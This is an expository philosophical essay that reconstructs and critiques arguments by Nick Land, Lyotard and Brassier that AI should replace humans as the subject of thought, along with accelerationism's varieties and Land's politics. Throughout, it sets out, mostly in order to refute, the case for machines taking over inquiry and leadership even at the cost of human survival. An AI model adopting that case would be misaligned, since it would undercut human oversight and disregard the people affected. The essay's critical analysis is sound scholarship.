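# Accelerationist arguments that AI should replace humanity as the subject of thought

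## The claim that machines should take over thinking from humans

In 1992 the British philosopher Nick Land, then a lecturer at the University of Warwick, wrote that the "high road to thinking" now passes through "a becoming inhuman of cognition" rather than the deepening of human cognition. He meant that the most important thinking of the future will happen in machines, and that anyone hoping for progress in thought should look there rather than to cleverer or better-educated people. The claim appears in "Circuitries", an essay first published in a Warwick philosophy journal and reprinted in his 2011 collection *Fanged Noumena*. Land guessed that artificial intelligence might still need a few decades to surpass the biological kind. He compared human brains to mediaeval villages, where engineering began but which were far too cramped for what it later became. In his account, human culture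 dissolves as thinking moves to machines.

Other writers have reached similar conclusions from quite different starting points, including the eventual death of the sun and the possibility that our everyday notions of belief and self are mistaken. All of them argue that AI should replace humans as the subject of thought, meaning whoever or whatever poses the questions, judges the answers and leads inquiry. A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than any human, but it is not the subject of thought, because a person decides what to add up and why the sum matters. Some of these writers think AI should take over that role even if humanity does not survive the change.

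### The argument in four steps

Few of these writers set out premises and a conclusion, and Land, who mixed philosophy with science fiction and slogans, did so least. The argument below is a reconstruction of their position.

1. Human cognition limits what humans can understand.
2. A non-human intelligence would escape those limits.
3. Understanding matters more than human leadership or human survival.
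4. So AI should take over as the subject of thought.

Human cognition has limits. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, for example. But the argument depends on limits that people cannot overcome with instruments, notation and teamwork, which have already helped them overcome many others. It is harder to show that a non-human intelligence would escape these limits, since a machine might have limits of its own or inherit human ones from the people who built it and the human writing it learned from. The claim that understanding matters more than human leadership or survival is a value judgement, so no discovery about brains or computers could establish it.

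The argument is also missing a premise. Someone might value understanding above everything else and still want humans in charge, if AI can pursue understanding as their adviser. To conclude that AI should take over, a defender also has to argue that human leadership holds understanding back.

None of the four steps is a forecast, though forecasts fill much of the writing on the subject. That writing tends to mix three claims: that AI will overtake human thought, that AI would understand more, and that AI ought to lead. Suppose a woman joins a village gardening club. One member predicts that she will be running it within a year, because she answers every email and nobody else wants the work. Another says she knows more about plants than all the others combined. A third thinks she ought to be in charge. The prediction may come true even if she is a poor gardener, and she may know the most about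 plants without ever running the club. Even if she knows the most and is certain to end up in charge, it does not follow that she ought to be. Anyone arguing that she ought to be would have to say what the club is for, since the members may have joined mostly for the company, and she may be planning to turn the tea hut into a place to propagate plants.

Land's 1992 passage shifts between three kinds of claim. Its guess about a few decades is a forecast, and its comparison with villages is about how much a mind can understand. The phrase "high road" sounds like a recommendation, but the surrounding text gives no reason for humans to want thought to continue without them.

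### Kant, anthropocentrism and the posthuman

The idea that human minds have a built-in limit owes most to the German philosopher Immanuel Kant. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant argued that the senses supply the raw material of experience, which the mind arranges in space and time and brings under concepts such as cause and substance. We therefore know things only as they appear to minds like ours. Kant called a thing as it appears a phenomenon and a thing as it is in itself a noumenon. People often compare this to wearing green-tinted spectacles that can never come off, so the wearer cannot check how much of the green belongs to the world. The comparison understates Kant's claim, because he thought the mind supplies even space and time.

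Kant did not think it a misfortune that we can know only phenomena. He considered this real knowledge, and so thought physics was secure. Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier, who edited *Fanged Noumena*, present Land as a reader who saw the same doctrine as a barrier against the unknown. The collection's title implies that noumena are dangerous.

Kant allowed that other thinking beings might not share our forms of space and time, but their different forms would only give them different appearances. On a strict reading of Kant, then, a machine would not reach the noumenon, the thing in itself, just by being unlike us. Anyone who uses Kant to argue that AI could escape human limits must either change his theory or settle for a more modest kind of escape, such as grasping patterns too large for a human mind.

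Anthropocentrism is the habit of treating human needs, concepts or experience as the measure of reality or value. Someone can reject it about reality without rejecting it about value. An astronomer, for example, can give up the belief that the universe revolves around us and still think that a child's pain matters more than a comet. People who argue for replacing humanity often begin by rejecting anthropocentrism about reality and end by rejecting it about value. The history of science supports the first step, but the second needs a separate argument.

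Transhumanism also differs from posthumanism. Transhumanists want to improve humans. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* says they hope for lives that last for centuries, senses that take in colours we have no names for, and an average person who thinks faster and deeper than Einstein. They disagree among themselves, and *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes how leading figures such as Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil contradict core tenets of Max More, who regards himself as the movement's modern founder. But the beneficiaries are people, or what people turn into. Posthumanism covers views that deny humans a privileged place among minds, or that consider minds descended from us but no longer human. The terms are easy to confuse because transhumanists also speak of posthumans. In his 2006 essay "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", Bostrom invites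 the reader to imagine a 170th birthday in excellent health. The person who becomes posthuman in his essay is still there afterwards, whereas Land's sentence doesn't describe a person becoming anything.

### Four meanings of accelerationism

Land's position is usually called accelerationism, a word the critic Benjamin Noys brought into its current use in 2010 as a term of criticism. According to the philosopher Vincent Lê, in *The no-human future* (2026), Noys was describing a strand of French theory that wished "to radicalise capitalism itself: the worse the better". The word has since spread to movements that oppose one another.

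Land came to accept accelerationism, which he explains through two kinds of feedback in his 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room's temperature steady, turning the heating down when the room warms up. In positive feedback, a change brings on more of the same change. Land holds that commerce and industry drive each other's growth in this second way, and he calls the loop capitalism. The French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari used "deterritorialisation" for the loosening of fixed social codes and roles, which they saw capitalism doing constantly. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), they wondered whether the revolutionary path might be to go further in that direction and "accelerate the process". Land answers yes, and adds that capital revolutionises itself more thoroughly than any outside revolution could. In his view,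 the loop has no purpose beyond its own growth, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". He wants it to run faster because it carries thought beyond the human.

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wanted to keep the technology and leave capitalism behind. Their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), published on the website Critical Legal Thinking, credits Land with the most acute account of capitalist speed but objects that he "confuses speed with acceleration". They argue that capitalism moves fast, but only within fixed limits. As evidence, they point out that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that capitalism would cut work to three hours a day, yet work has spread into the rest of life, and that people have marginally better gadgets instead of space travel. Srnicek and Williams propose to turn the existing infrastructure to common ends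 through planning, and they admire Project Cybersyn, a Chilean experiment that combined cybernetics with economic modelling. For them, the goal of real democracy is "collective self-mastery". Left-wing accelerationism is therefore not a case of the four-step argument, because it keeps humans in charge.

Land replied in 2017 that nobody can separate capitalism from technological acceleration, because anything that consistently promotes acceleration is essentially capital. This argument is too easy because it rules out a left-wing version by definition and leaves open whether a public body could drive technology forward. Land's other remark, that the movement had already turned back into ordinary socialism, has proved more accurate. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, writes that few on any side still claim the label and that what remains of left-wing accelerationism has become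 more sober and restrained.

Security agencies use the word "accelerationism" differently. On 15 March 2019 an Australian gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and his manifesto had a section on accelerationism as a tactic. White supremacist accelerationists use terror to intensify racial conflict until society collapses, hoping to found a white state afterwards. When Australia's security agency raised its terrorism threat level in August 2024, Lê reports, its director-general named accelerationists among the reasons. These accelerationists are concerned with which humans should rule, and whether humans should do the thinking is not part of their dispute.

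Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a technology-industry movement that began online in 2022 and calls for the fastest possible development of AI. Marc Andreessen, an investor who has identified with it, says that the union of technology and capital "may be the most pro-human thing there is", which is close to the opposite of Land's view. In Noys's less reassuring account, the movement aims to spread human consciousness through the universe, "or whatever replaces that consciousness". That aim could be met even if human consciousness were replaced.

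### Nick Land

Land was born in 1962, wrote a doctoral thesis at the University of Essex on Martin Heidegger's reading of the poet Georg Trakl, and began teaching at Warwick in 1987. His early essays attacked capitalism and empire from the left. An article in Triple Ampersand (2025) says that in 1988 Land considered feminist politics the only resolutely revolutionary politics, and dates his clear interest in cybernetics to "Circuitries". By 1993, according to Lê, Land had concluded that capitalism's technological innovation would do more than any uprising to undermine human self-importance.

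In 1995 Land and the philosopher Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or CCRU, a collective at Warwick that combined philosophy with cyberpunk fiction, jungle music, the occult and heavy amphetamine use. Its circle included the cultural theorist Mark Fisher and the musician Steve Goodman, who records as Kode9. According to a profile in Dazed, the CCRU influenced music and art before it influenced philosophy. Land resigned from Warwick in 1998 and had a breakdown around the turn of the century. One of his doctoral students, writing in Prospect's *Nick Land* (2017), remembers a supervisor who was "brilliant, if remarkably immature" and who then disappeared for years.

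Land resurfaced in Shanghai, now on the political right. His long essay "The Dark Enlightenment" became a founding text of neo-reaction, an online movement that rejects democracy and equality. With the American blogger Curtis Yarvin, Land attacked "the Cathedral", their name for the universities, media and other progressive institutions. Matthew d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, quotes the complaint that these institutions obstruct "acceleration into techno-commercial Singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. The hostility to democracy connects with Land's older philosophy because voters and regulators slow this acceleration.

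Land's views on race are harder to connect with the claim that machines should take over thinking. He describes himself, though not always in those words, as a "race realist", and rejects the post-war ethical order because he believes ethnic groups differ in their average traits. D'Ancona calls these ideas repellent and says that "human biodiversity", a phrase used in Land's circles, is a euphemism for racial science. In an interview with Monica Sobchak, *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* (2025), Land said that demographic change alarms him "because I like liberalism", which he thinks depends on a trust that mass immigration erodes. Lê argues that one motive, the wish to puncture human narcissism, lies behind all of Land's changes of position. This explains the essays on capital and AI better than it explains why a writer who in 1992 looked forward to the end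 of "anthropoid particularity" now worries about which humans settle where. The four-step argument does not depend on any of these opinions, so a person could accept it and reject Land's politics entirely.

Attention to Land rose sharply in 2025. Andreessen had already named him among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. In October Land debated the far-right Russian philosopher Aleksandr Dugin, and a guest on Tucker Carlson's American talk show spent much of an episode discussing Land and demons. Lê's study *Unknown Lands* came out the same year, and Cameron Hurst's *Land Down Under* (2026) describes a stream of people arriving for its launch at a Baptist church in Melbourne.

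Land's influence in Silicon Valley is difficult to measure. Sobchak writes that people there see him as an almost mythic figure, and d'Ancona writes that every self-respecting "tech bro" owns a worn copy of *Fanged Noumena*, but neither gives figures. Land told the magazine Compact that it was wrong to imagine a drug-fuelled thought of his taking hold in the industry, because the direction of influence "is completely the other way".

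## Nick Land's first argument: human thought cannot reach reality

Land argued in a series of essays and one book, written between 1988 and 1994, that human thinking shuts reality out and that something inhuman will have to break in. He thought Kant had shown that the mind encounters only what already fits its own forms. For Land, death is the plainest evidence of a reality that does not fit. From about 1992 he held that capitalism, and the machines it produces, were starting to do to human thought as a whole what death does to each thinker. Readers have to piece this reasoning together because the later essays mix philosophy with scenes from *Blade Runner* and *Terminator*.

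### Kant and the customs form

*Kant, Capital, and the Prohibition of Incest* (Land 1988) begins with apartheid South Africa's "homelands", nominally self-governing territories to which the white government assigned black South Africans. The policy kept black workers close enough to employ while denying them a vote in South Africa. Land claims that rich countries run the world economy in the same way, bringing in cheap labour and sending the political trouble abroad. In his account, an industrial society needs contact with outsiders to grow but tries to remain unchanged by it. He calls this "inhibited synthesis", where synthesis means any encounter that adds something new.

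Land finds the same pattern in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. Kant called a judgement analytic if it only unpacks a concept, as "a bachelor is unmarried" does, and synthetic if it adds something to the concept. He called knowledge a posteriori if it comes from experience and a priori if it does not. Kant thought earlier philosophers had assumed that all synthetic knowledge comes from experience, and he argued that some of it is a priori. For example, the principle that every event has a cause is a claim about the world, but we do not learn it by checking events one at a time. In his view, we can know it in advance because the mind puts whatever it experiences into causal order.

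Land objects to the idea that we know "in advance" what form everything outside us must take. If we do, what is outside us can appear to us only in that form, and so it is "no longer fully other". He repeatedly compares this with commerce. The argument can be illustrated with a port whose customs form has one box for an item's price and another for its owner. Ships may bring goods that nobody there has seen before, but the clerks can record them only as items with a price and an owner, and they can't record anything that has neither. An essay on Land from Verso Books describes two unequal exchanges, between Kant's knowing subject and experience and between the capitalist centre and its colonies.

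The comparison is flawed because governments and employers chose the terms of colonial trade and could have chosen others, whereas nobody chose to experience things in space and time. Land ended the 1988 essay by calling for revolutionary violence led by women, who he thought had the least stake in nations and family names, and he expected the revolt to end Kantian thought along with modernity. It is hard to see how a revolt could abolish the idea of causality the way it can abolish a pass law. If the limits come from how human minds are built, the obvious remedy is a different kind of mind, which may be one reason Land later placed his hopes in machines.

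In the essay, Land also argues against Kant on grounds unrelated to economics. Kant says our concepts apply only to appearances, yet he needs concepts, including the concept of reality, to distinguish appearances from things in themselves. So Kant, Land complains, "still wants to say something about radical alterity" after giving up the right to do so. Kant's reply was to distinguish thinking of a thing from knowing it, and to treat the noumenon as a marker of where knowledge stops. We can then think of something beyond appearances without claiming to know what it is. Land answers that human thought still decides what counts as outside it. That is true, but it is not obviously a fault in Kant, and Land faces the same difficulty when he makes his own claims about what lies beyond appearances.

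### Death as the test of a philosophy

If every thought turns its object into something for us, better thinking cannot reach reality. Lê (2018), in *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science*, reconstructs Land's next step, drawing partly on *The Thirst for Annihilation* (1992), Land's book about the French writer Georges Bataille. On this reading, we reach reality only where thinking fails, and it fails at death. Nobody can fit their own death into their picture of the world, because the picture disappears when they die. Land therefore makes death the test of every philosophy. Philosophers may claim to grasp reality only to the extent that they admit their philosophy will disappear, along with everyone who could think it. Land's book also presents this as a matter of taste, saying that philosophers should "avoid the vulgarity of anthropomorphism".

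A system fails the test if its author holds that reality is fully thinkable in principle, as Land believed Hegel did. A materialist system also fails if its author defines matter precisely and then claims that everything consists of it, because this replaces the unknown thing with a concept. Lê quotes Land's alternative, a materialism that is "not a doctrine, but an expedition".

But thought never encounters death because, as the Greek philosopher Epicurus pointed out, where death is, we are not. People can expect to die, dread it and watch others die, but all of this is ordinary thinking about an ordinary fact. Mortality does show that the world does not depend on any one of us, but Kant could agree with that, and we learn nothing from it about what the world is like apart from us.

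Land also uses "death" in a sense to which Epicurus's argument doesn't apply. In "Making it with Death" (1993), he adopts Freud's hypothesis of a death drive, a tendency in living things to return to the inorganic state they came from. Freud thought that an organism fights off threats because it "wants to die only in its own way". Land removes any suggestion of a wish and treats the drive as a tendency of energy to run down, as unmysterious as "a river's search for the sea", with living things as detours along the way. Death is then a process that goes on in matter all the time. But this is a theory of what reality is like, and Land states it in concepts borrowed from hydraulics and biology, so it fails by the standard he applied to other materialists.

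### Capitalism takes over from death

Death is also a poor way to get human thought in general past its limits, because people die one at a time and the survivors go on thinking as before. Lê dates Land's turn to capitalism to 1993, but it is already well under way in "Circuitries", from 1992.

Land took his materials from Deleuze and Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus*, which describes a society as a set of codes that channel what people want and do. In a feudal village, for example, custom settles where a family lives, whom it works for and what dues it pays. Deterritorialisation loosens such codes. A serf who leaves to work for wages may do the same digging as before, but now does it for whoever pays. Money spreads the loosening because it allows people to exchange anything for anything else. Deleuze and Guattari call the far end of this process the "body without organs", a phrase from the French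 playwright Antonin Artaud, meaning a body whose parts have no fixed functions. A society in that condition would have no settled roles.

They also thought of desire as something that produces, whereas Freud's followers thought of it as longing for something missing. They wrote of "desiring machines". Tuomas (2022) points out in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, an article in the Lithuanian philosophy journal *Problemos*, that Land reversed the phrase to "machinic desire". In Land's version, desire runs through people without belonging to them.

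For Kant, critique meant reason examining which of its own claims were legitimate. Land thinks markets and machines do a rougher version of this without anybody reasoning, since they can wipe out a tradition by making it unprofitable, without having to refute it. In "Circuitries", Land writes that "cybernetics is the reality of critique". The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback, in the 1940s. Wiener and his successors prized stability and regarded positive feedback as a fault that ends in breakdown. Land replies that some runaway processes last because they redesign themselves as they go. One of his examples is the chemist Ilya Prigogine's "dissipative structures", patterns such as whirlpools that persist by using up energy. Land thinks capitalism is another such process.

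In "Machinic Desire" (1993), Land turns the theory into a story about AI. He argues that the whole technical economy is already turning into AI, so readers should not expect a laboratory to finish it one day as a product. He describes what humans take for the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself from human resources. Taken literally, this means that the future causes the past, a claim Land supports mainly with time-travel films and a paradoxical account of time. In a more sober version, a company that expects thinking machines will build the factories that make them more likely. Mackay and Brassier say that Land wanted his own writing to work like this, as hype that helps to bring about what it describes. Such loops certainly exist, but people's present beliefs about the future drive them.

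The same essay makes a better argument, based on research on the origin of life. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that clay crystals were the first things on earth to copy themselves, and that DNA began as part of their machinery but later copied itself without them. The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines are now taking over from humans as DNA took over from clay, and Land quotes him with approval. Nobody has shown that Cairns-Smith was right about clay, but it is plausible that a useful component can replace the thing it served without anyone planning it.

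Land gave "Meltdown" as a talk at Warwick in May 1994 and published it in 1997. It is the most extreme of these essays. Lê quotes its best-known line, "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". The essay also lists dates from 1500, 1756 and 1884 through to 2011, with the gap between them halving each time from 256 years down to one. If the halving continued, the gaps would total 512 years, so history should have finished accelerating in 2012, but it did not. Tuomas uses the dates against Land and adds that the idea of a technological singularity has faded in this century. He published that claim in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and it has held up about as poorly as the dates. Land's vaguer guess in "Circuitries", that machines might need a few decades to overtake us, has held up much better. But even a correct date would not show whether the machines understand reality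 or have only overtaken us.

### What Land changed in Deleuze and Guattari

Deleuze and Guattari thought that capitalism dissolves codes but also rebuilds them, and they called the rebuilding reterritorialisation. The serf who left the village for the factory acquires a passport, a national anthem and a family home to pay for. Capitalism needs the state and the family to keep production organised, so it never finishes dissolving codes. On Lê's reading of *Anti-Oedipus*, capitalism moves towards the body without organs but never reaches it, and a society that did reach it would simply have collapsed.

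Lê says that Land ignores this qualification and treats capitalism as nothing but loosening. That is slightly too strong, because Land does mention reterritorialisation. In "Machinic Desire", he assigns it to negative feedback, the kind a thermostat uses, and he sees the family and the state as parts of a "human security system" that holds the process back. But he drops Deleuze and Guattari's idea that rebuilding codes is part of how capitalism works, and treats the rebuilding as resistance to capitalism. He also sees no reason why the loosening should stop when a society, or a species, can no longer hold together.

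By 1980, when they published *A Thousand Plateaus*, Deleuze and Guattari had become more cautious. They warned against loosening everything at once and described Nazism as a suicidal impulse that had captured a state. In "Making it with Death", Land objects that the Nazis feared losing control above all else. They wanted obedience, racial purity, wives at home and conformist art. "Does anyone really think that Nazism is like letting go?" he asks. His point about the Nazis is reasonable, but Deleuze and Guattari were also warning about self-destruction itself, and Land answers that warning only by saying that he does not mind self-destruction.

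In *Escape Velocities* (2013), Alex Williams, who co-wrote the left-wing accelerationist manifesto, makes the rebuilding of codes one of his main objections. He observes that deregulation under Thatcher and Reagan coexisted easily with "pseudo-Victorian" family and religious values, and that new technology increasingly caters to the individual self, which Land expected it to dissolve. Tuomas points to the return of hard borders, and reports that Land himself found the rise of Facebook comically awful. A defender of Land could say that each rebuilt code is weaker than the one it replaces, so codes are still dissolving, only more slowly than he expected. The nuclear family is certainly looser than the clan, but modern borders, with their databases and fingerprint scanners, are much stricter than medieval ones.

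Noys objects to the politics behind "the worse the better". In a passage that Williams quotes, he describes thinkers who answer Marx's remark that capital is its own barrier by proposing to crash through that barrier. Noys has also called Land's position "Deleuzian Thatcherism". Tuomas thinks the label fits because Land, in calling for ever fewer restraints on markets, asks for much the same thing as an ordinary free-market politician. Land would reply that Thatcher hoped markets would strengthen the family and the nation, while he welcomes markets because he expects them to destroy both. He also doesn't think that things must get worse for people so that they can later get better for them. His aims do differ from Thatcher's, but people with either set of aims would vote for the same deregulation, which will not necessarily give them what they want.

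### A cure for narcissism

Lê traces all of Land's changes of position to a wish to undermine human narcissism. In 2018, Lê argued that people hide reality behind flattering pictures of themselves, so a philosopher who really loves wisdom has to pursue human extinction. Land wants capitalism to keep innovating until it produces AI "philosopher-kings" who can face reality as it is.

This argument gives AI two roles. One is to humble us, as death does, by showing us that there is thinking we cannot do. The other is to succeed us and see what we could not. AI can humble us without replacing anybody, just as a grandmaster who loses to a chess program learns something about the limits of human chess. Curing our narcissism also requires that we survive, since extinct people cannot become humbler. If Land really wants a mind that sees reality without distortion, he has to show that the successor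 would be such a mind, and our inability to follow its thoughts does not show this.

Land's defenders might answer that human vanity survives every discovery that should humble it, and that perhaps only removing humans would end it. After Copernicus argued that the earth was not the centre of the universe, people soon took pride in belonging to the species that had worked this out. But this would show at most that humans will always be vain, not that anyone else's knowledge depends on getting rid of them. A person's vain belief does not prevent a machine from having a true one. Land would have to show that human control keeps machines from thinking well, and in the essays of this period he mostly takes this for granted.

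### Does whatever destroys human thought know reality?

The power to destroy human thought cannot be what puts AI in touch with reality, because a large asteroid could destroy it too without understanding anything. Land therefore needs another reason to believe that AI would be in touch with reality. Lê suggests on his behalf that AI would be free of human self-centredness. But Lê also quotes a 2011 blog post in which Land says that what lies beyond the singularity is "absolutely inconceivable". If it is, Land cannot know that machines would see reality undistorted. They might have distortions of their own, as Kant's theory would lead us to expect. In 1988 Land accused Kant of talking about something he had declared off limits, and the same accusation now applies to Land. Ray Brassier raised a version of it against Land in a 2010 talk, asking how he could bypass representation and speak about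 matter itself.

Land does have a reply, which is to talk about what works instead of knowledge. In "Circuitries", he says cybernetics develops "functionally, and not representationally". A system can deal with the world successfully without having a picture of it. Bacteria, which he admires in "Meltdown", have become resistant to one antibiotic after another without a theory of chemistry. On this view, we could tell from what a machine managed to do that it was in closer touch with reality than we are, even if its thoughts meant nothing to us.

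This is the most useful idea in the essays, but it weakens Land's argument considerably. If we can judge machines by results that we recognise, they are not absolutely inconceivable. Those results would also show only that machines cope with more of the world than we do, not that they have reached things in themselves. The reply also undermines the reason for wanting AI. Bacteria already have successful contact with the world, but people who would give up human leadership for the sake of understanding presumably want somebody to understand something.

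Williams reports a more technical objection from the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani, who takes it from the philosopher of science Giuseppe Longo. Digital computers work in separate steps and with rounded numbers, while many natural processes are continuous. In a system like the weather, a tiny rounding error at the start can lead to a completely different forecast. An economy of algorithms would therefore always miss part of the reality it was supposed to capture. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI will grasp reality exactly as it is. It is weaker against the modest claim that AI would understand more than we do, because humans round their numbers too, and computers still improve weather forecasts.

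### Is capital a human process?

Land's argument requires capitalism to be inhuman. If capitalism is only people buying and selling, its victory over human thought is a victory of some people over others. Tuomas argues that capital cannot circulate without human labour, and that strikes demonstrate this. Land says little about labour, and in "Making it with Death" he announces his "complete indifference to the category of work".

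In "Machinic Desire", Land rejects the usual explanation of capitalism as a human affair, which is that it runs on people's selfishness. He calls greed an obsolete category and asks what could be more impersonal than striving to turn ten billion dollars into twenty. This is a good question, because the second ten billion will hardly change how its owner lives, and if the owner loses interest, a fund manager or trading software can carry on. Capitalism still depends on humans, but this does not refute Land, who admits that the invading intelligence must build itself from human resources. He could again compare it to DNA, which, if Cairns-Smith was right, once depended on clay.

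But an impersonal process can still be human. Nobody controls the English language, and it changes without a plan, but it would die out if people stopped using it. Capitalism could be human in the same way for as long as it needs workers and customers. If automation one day removes the need for both, Land will have been right about where capitalism was going, but until then he is presenting a forecast as though it had already happened.

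Tuomas also asks why anyone should expect capital, once free of human purposes, to move towards greater intelligence. It might make no progress, or bring itself to a halt. He thinks climate change could cause such a halt, because accelerating industry damages the climate and the damage may arrive before the singularity. He found only a few passing mentions of climate change in Land's work. Land could reply that he never promised the planet would stay safe, and that a hotter planet would threaten a machine intelligence less than it threatens humans. AI has also advanced much faster since 2022 than Tuomas expected. Even so, machines need power stations and chip factories, and floods and heatwaves can put both out of action.

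### Thinking and being

Williams's deepest objection is that Land erases the difference between thinking and being. Land follows Deleuze in treating reality as made up of differences, with thoughts on the same level as things. Williams, who takes the point from Brassier, argues that this implies everything thinks to some extent, even stones. He also says that Land can no longer explain what is special about logical thought, or about thought governed by rules. Readers could then assess a theory only by how strongly it affects them.

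Land's claim in "Machinic Desire" that thought is "something that matter can do" does not imply that stones think. Digestion is also something that matter can do, and stones do not digest. Land can say, as most neuroscientists would, that only certain arrangements of matter think. He can add that people who want to keep thought separate from the physical world are still hoping for a soul.

The problem about rules is harder. A faulty calculator that shows 5 as the sum of two and two follows the laws of physics just as a working one does. We call it faulty because the answer is wrong, and for that we need a standard of correctness as well as a description of what the circuits do. In "Circuitries", Land says of those caught up in the new technology that "we no longer judge at all, we function". But he still makes judgments himself. When he accuses philosophers of anthropomorphism, he means that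 they have got the world wrong, and when he looks forward to machine thought, he expects it to do better. If there is only functioning, then human thought functions too, and he has no grounds for saying that a machine's would be closer to the truth.

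## The death of the sun and thought without bodies: Lyotard and Brassier

Land expected markets and machines to end human thought. The sun will end it anyway in about five billion years, unless our descendants have left the earth or moved it. In "Can Thought Go On without a Body?", the first essay in *The Inhuman* (1991), the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard asked what thought would need to survive. The essay, which began as a seminar in Siegen, Germany, has two speakers, HE and SHE. HE wants to build a mind that can run without a human body. SHE describes what such a mind would need before she would accept that it thinks. Ray Brassier later argued that escaping the sun's death would only delay the end of thought, because the universe will run down too. He drew a conclusion from this about reality rather than about machines.

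### HE: new hardware for thought

HE tells philosophers that the time for their unanswerable questions is limited, because everyone who might answer them will die when the sun does. HE compares the sun to a man in his early forties who can expect to live to eighty. HE calls the sun's death the only serious question facing humanity and considers wars and politics insignificant by comparison.

HE has heard from philosophers that nobody can think of an absolute end, because thinking of a limit requires being on both sides of it. Ordinary deaths pose no such problem, since survivors are on the far side of the limit. Even novels about nuclear war usually leave someone alive to tell the story. But nobody will be left to know that the sun has died. Land's difficulty, that people die one at a time while others go on thinking, therefore doesn't arise here.

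HE's solution starts from a very broad idea of technology, which includes even the way tiny algae take in information about their surroundings and use it to stay alive. Humans do the same thing with a larger memory and a language that can describe itself. On this view the body is hardware and thought is software, so engineers need to find hardware that can run thought without depending on the earth. HE even claims that all current research, from dietetics to nuclear physics, is really aimed at this goal. That is true only in the loose sense that some of the results might one day be useful for it.

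Woodward (2012), in *The End of Time*, corrects Lyotard's claim that the sun will explode. It has too little mass for that and will instead swell into a red giant and swallow the earth. Woodward also mentions a proposal to widen the earth's orbit using the gravity of passing asteroids. The astronomers he cites note that this would help every living thing, whereas space lifeboats would have room for only a small fraction of humanity. The lifeboats might also carry human bodies. So the death of the sun does not by itself require a mind without a human body.

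### SHE: a mind that suffers

HE himself raises one objection, taken from the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Computers follow binary logic, whereas people cope with ambiguity and can tell what matters without checking everything. People think by analogy, much as an eye finds its way around a scene, so a machine that does more than logic should take the body as its model. Dreyfus had in mind programs that followed rules written by people. Neural networks, which learn from examples, now handle ambiguous sentences and blurred pictures well while running on binary hardware, so calculating in ones and zeros does not confine a machine to yes-or-no thoughts.

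SHE's deeper worry is that machines might never be uncomfortable with what they already have in memory, in which case "why would they ever start thinking?" SHE thinks pain is part of thinking. Someone looking at the front of a house knows that it has a back, and that there will always be more to see. SHE thinks writers and painters are in the same position, because whatever they produce leaves something unsaid. They have to give up ideas they are comfortable with and wait, painfully, for one that hasn't arrived, as a calligrapher empties the mind before the brush moves.

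SHE adds that human bodies have a gender. Each sex lacks something it can neither supply nor fully understand, and this lack produces the desire that keeps thought going. The machine would have to take that desire into space. Otherwise, SHE says, entropy, the tendency of order to decay, will still be the pilot of the escaping spaceship.

Her question about what starts thought is the best in the essay. A pocket calculator never starts anything, which is one reason it is not the subject of thought. But it isn't clear that only suffering can start a mind thinking, since curiosity is often pleasant. A learning program changes when its predictions fail, and we needn't suppose it is in pain. SHE could answer that such a program only corrects errors somebody else has defined, while a real thinker can become dissatisfied with an answer everyone accepts. This difference is important, but it concerns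 who sets the standard, and a mind might set its own without being hurt. Her argument about gender is weaker, because ignorance and loneliness also leave people incomplete, and she doesn't show that a mind without sexual difference would want nothing.

SHE accepts nearly all of HE's physics and never says that the project is impossible, but she admits that she has no idea whether anyone could carry it out. If engineers did meet her conditions, their machine would have needs, discomforts and something like a body. The mind most worth saving from the sun's death would then be much closer to a human one than the intelligence Land looked forward to.

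### Lyotard's view of the story

Woodward argues that readers miss the irony when they assume, as they often do, that HE speaks for Lyotard. Lyotard retold the solar story in several essays, and in one he attributed it to "the system", his name for modern science and capitalism working together. A later version, quoted in *Lyotard's Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe*, ends with the request "not that it be believed, only that we reflect on it". In his introduction to *The Inhuman*, Lyotard declines to adopt the idea that history is a growth of complexity, and asks what politics can still be "except resistance to this inhuman".

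Lyotard's objection is partly moral. If only the survival of complex organisation matters, anyone who uses energy inefficiently is expendable, and he feared this reasoning would condemn the whole Third World. The British philosopher Keith Ansell Pearson, whom Woodward discusses, disputes the science instead. Evolution doesn't aim at complexity, and simple organisms often survive better than complicated ones. If the asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs had missed the earth, humans might never have evolved in their present form. So nobody can claim that nature intends brains, or computers after them, to carry complexity further.

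Lyotard also distinguishes two things called inhuman. One is the system, which grows without any purpose. The other is an unsettled, childlike part of the mind that never quite fits the adult world and that drives art and thought. Lyotard admits that he once believed the system could express this part of the mind, and he now calls that a mistake. A few years later, Land adopted a similar belief about capitalism.

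### Brassier's argument from extinction

In *Nihil Unbound* (2007), Brassier takes the end of thought more literally than Lyotard did. He wants to refute what the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux calls correlationism, the view that we can never consider the world apart from our thinking, or our thinking apart from the world. Meillassoux traces this view to Kant and argues against it using events that happened before anyone existed to think about them, such as the formation of the earth about 4.56 billion years ago. Correlationists can agree that the earth formed then, but they have to add "for us", and Meillassoux thinks this addition ruins the scientific claim.

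Brassier suspects that correlationists can live with the addition. They can reply that people think about the early earth now, so even a world before thought is one that we posit. Brassier therefore turns to the future. Some minds might escape the death of the sun, but he argues that none will survive the end of the universe, in perhaps a trillion trillion trillion years, when matter will no longer hold together. He concludes that thought is a perishable thing like any other, so the existence of things cannot depend on it. In a sentence that Woodward quotes, he writes that "extinction turns thinking inside out". He also borrows HE's remark that everything is dead already, since the certainty of the end makes thought perishable now.

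A correlationist could again answer that we posit the world after thought from the present, just as we posit the world before it. Brassier would reply that extinction is more than a future event, because it changes what thought is at every time. But people already had good reasons to consider thought perishable, such as the effects of strokes and anaesthetics. Anyone unpersuaded by those reasons can treat extinction as another object of thought.

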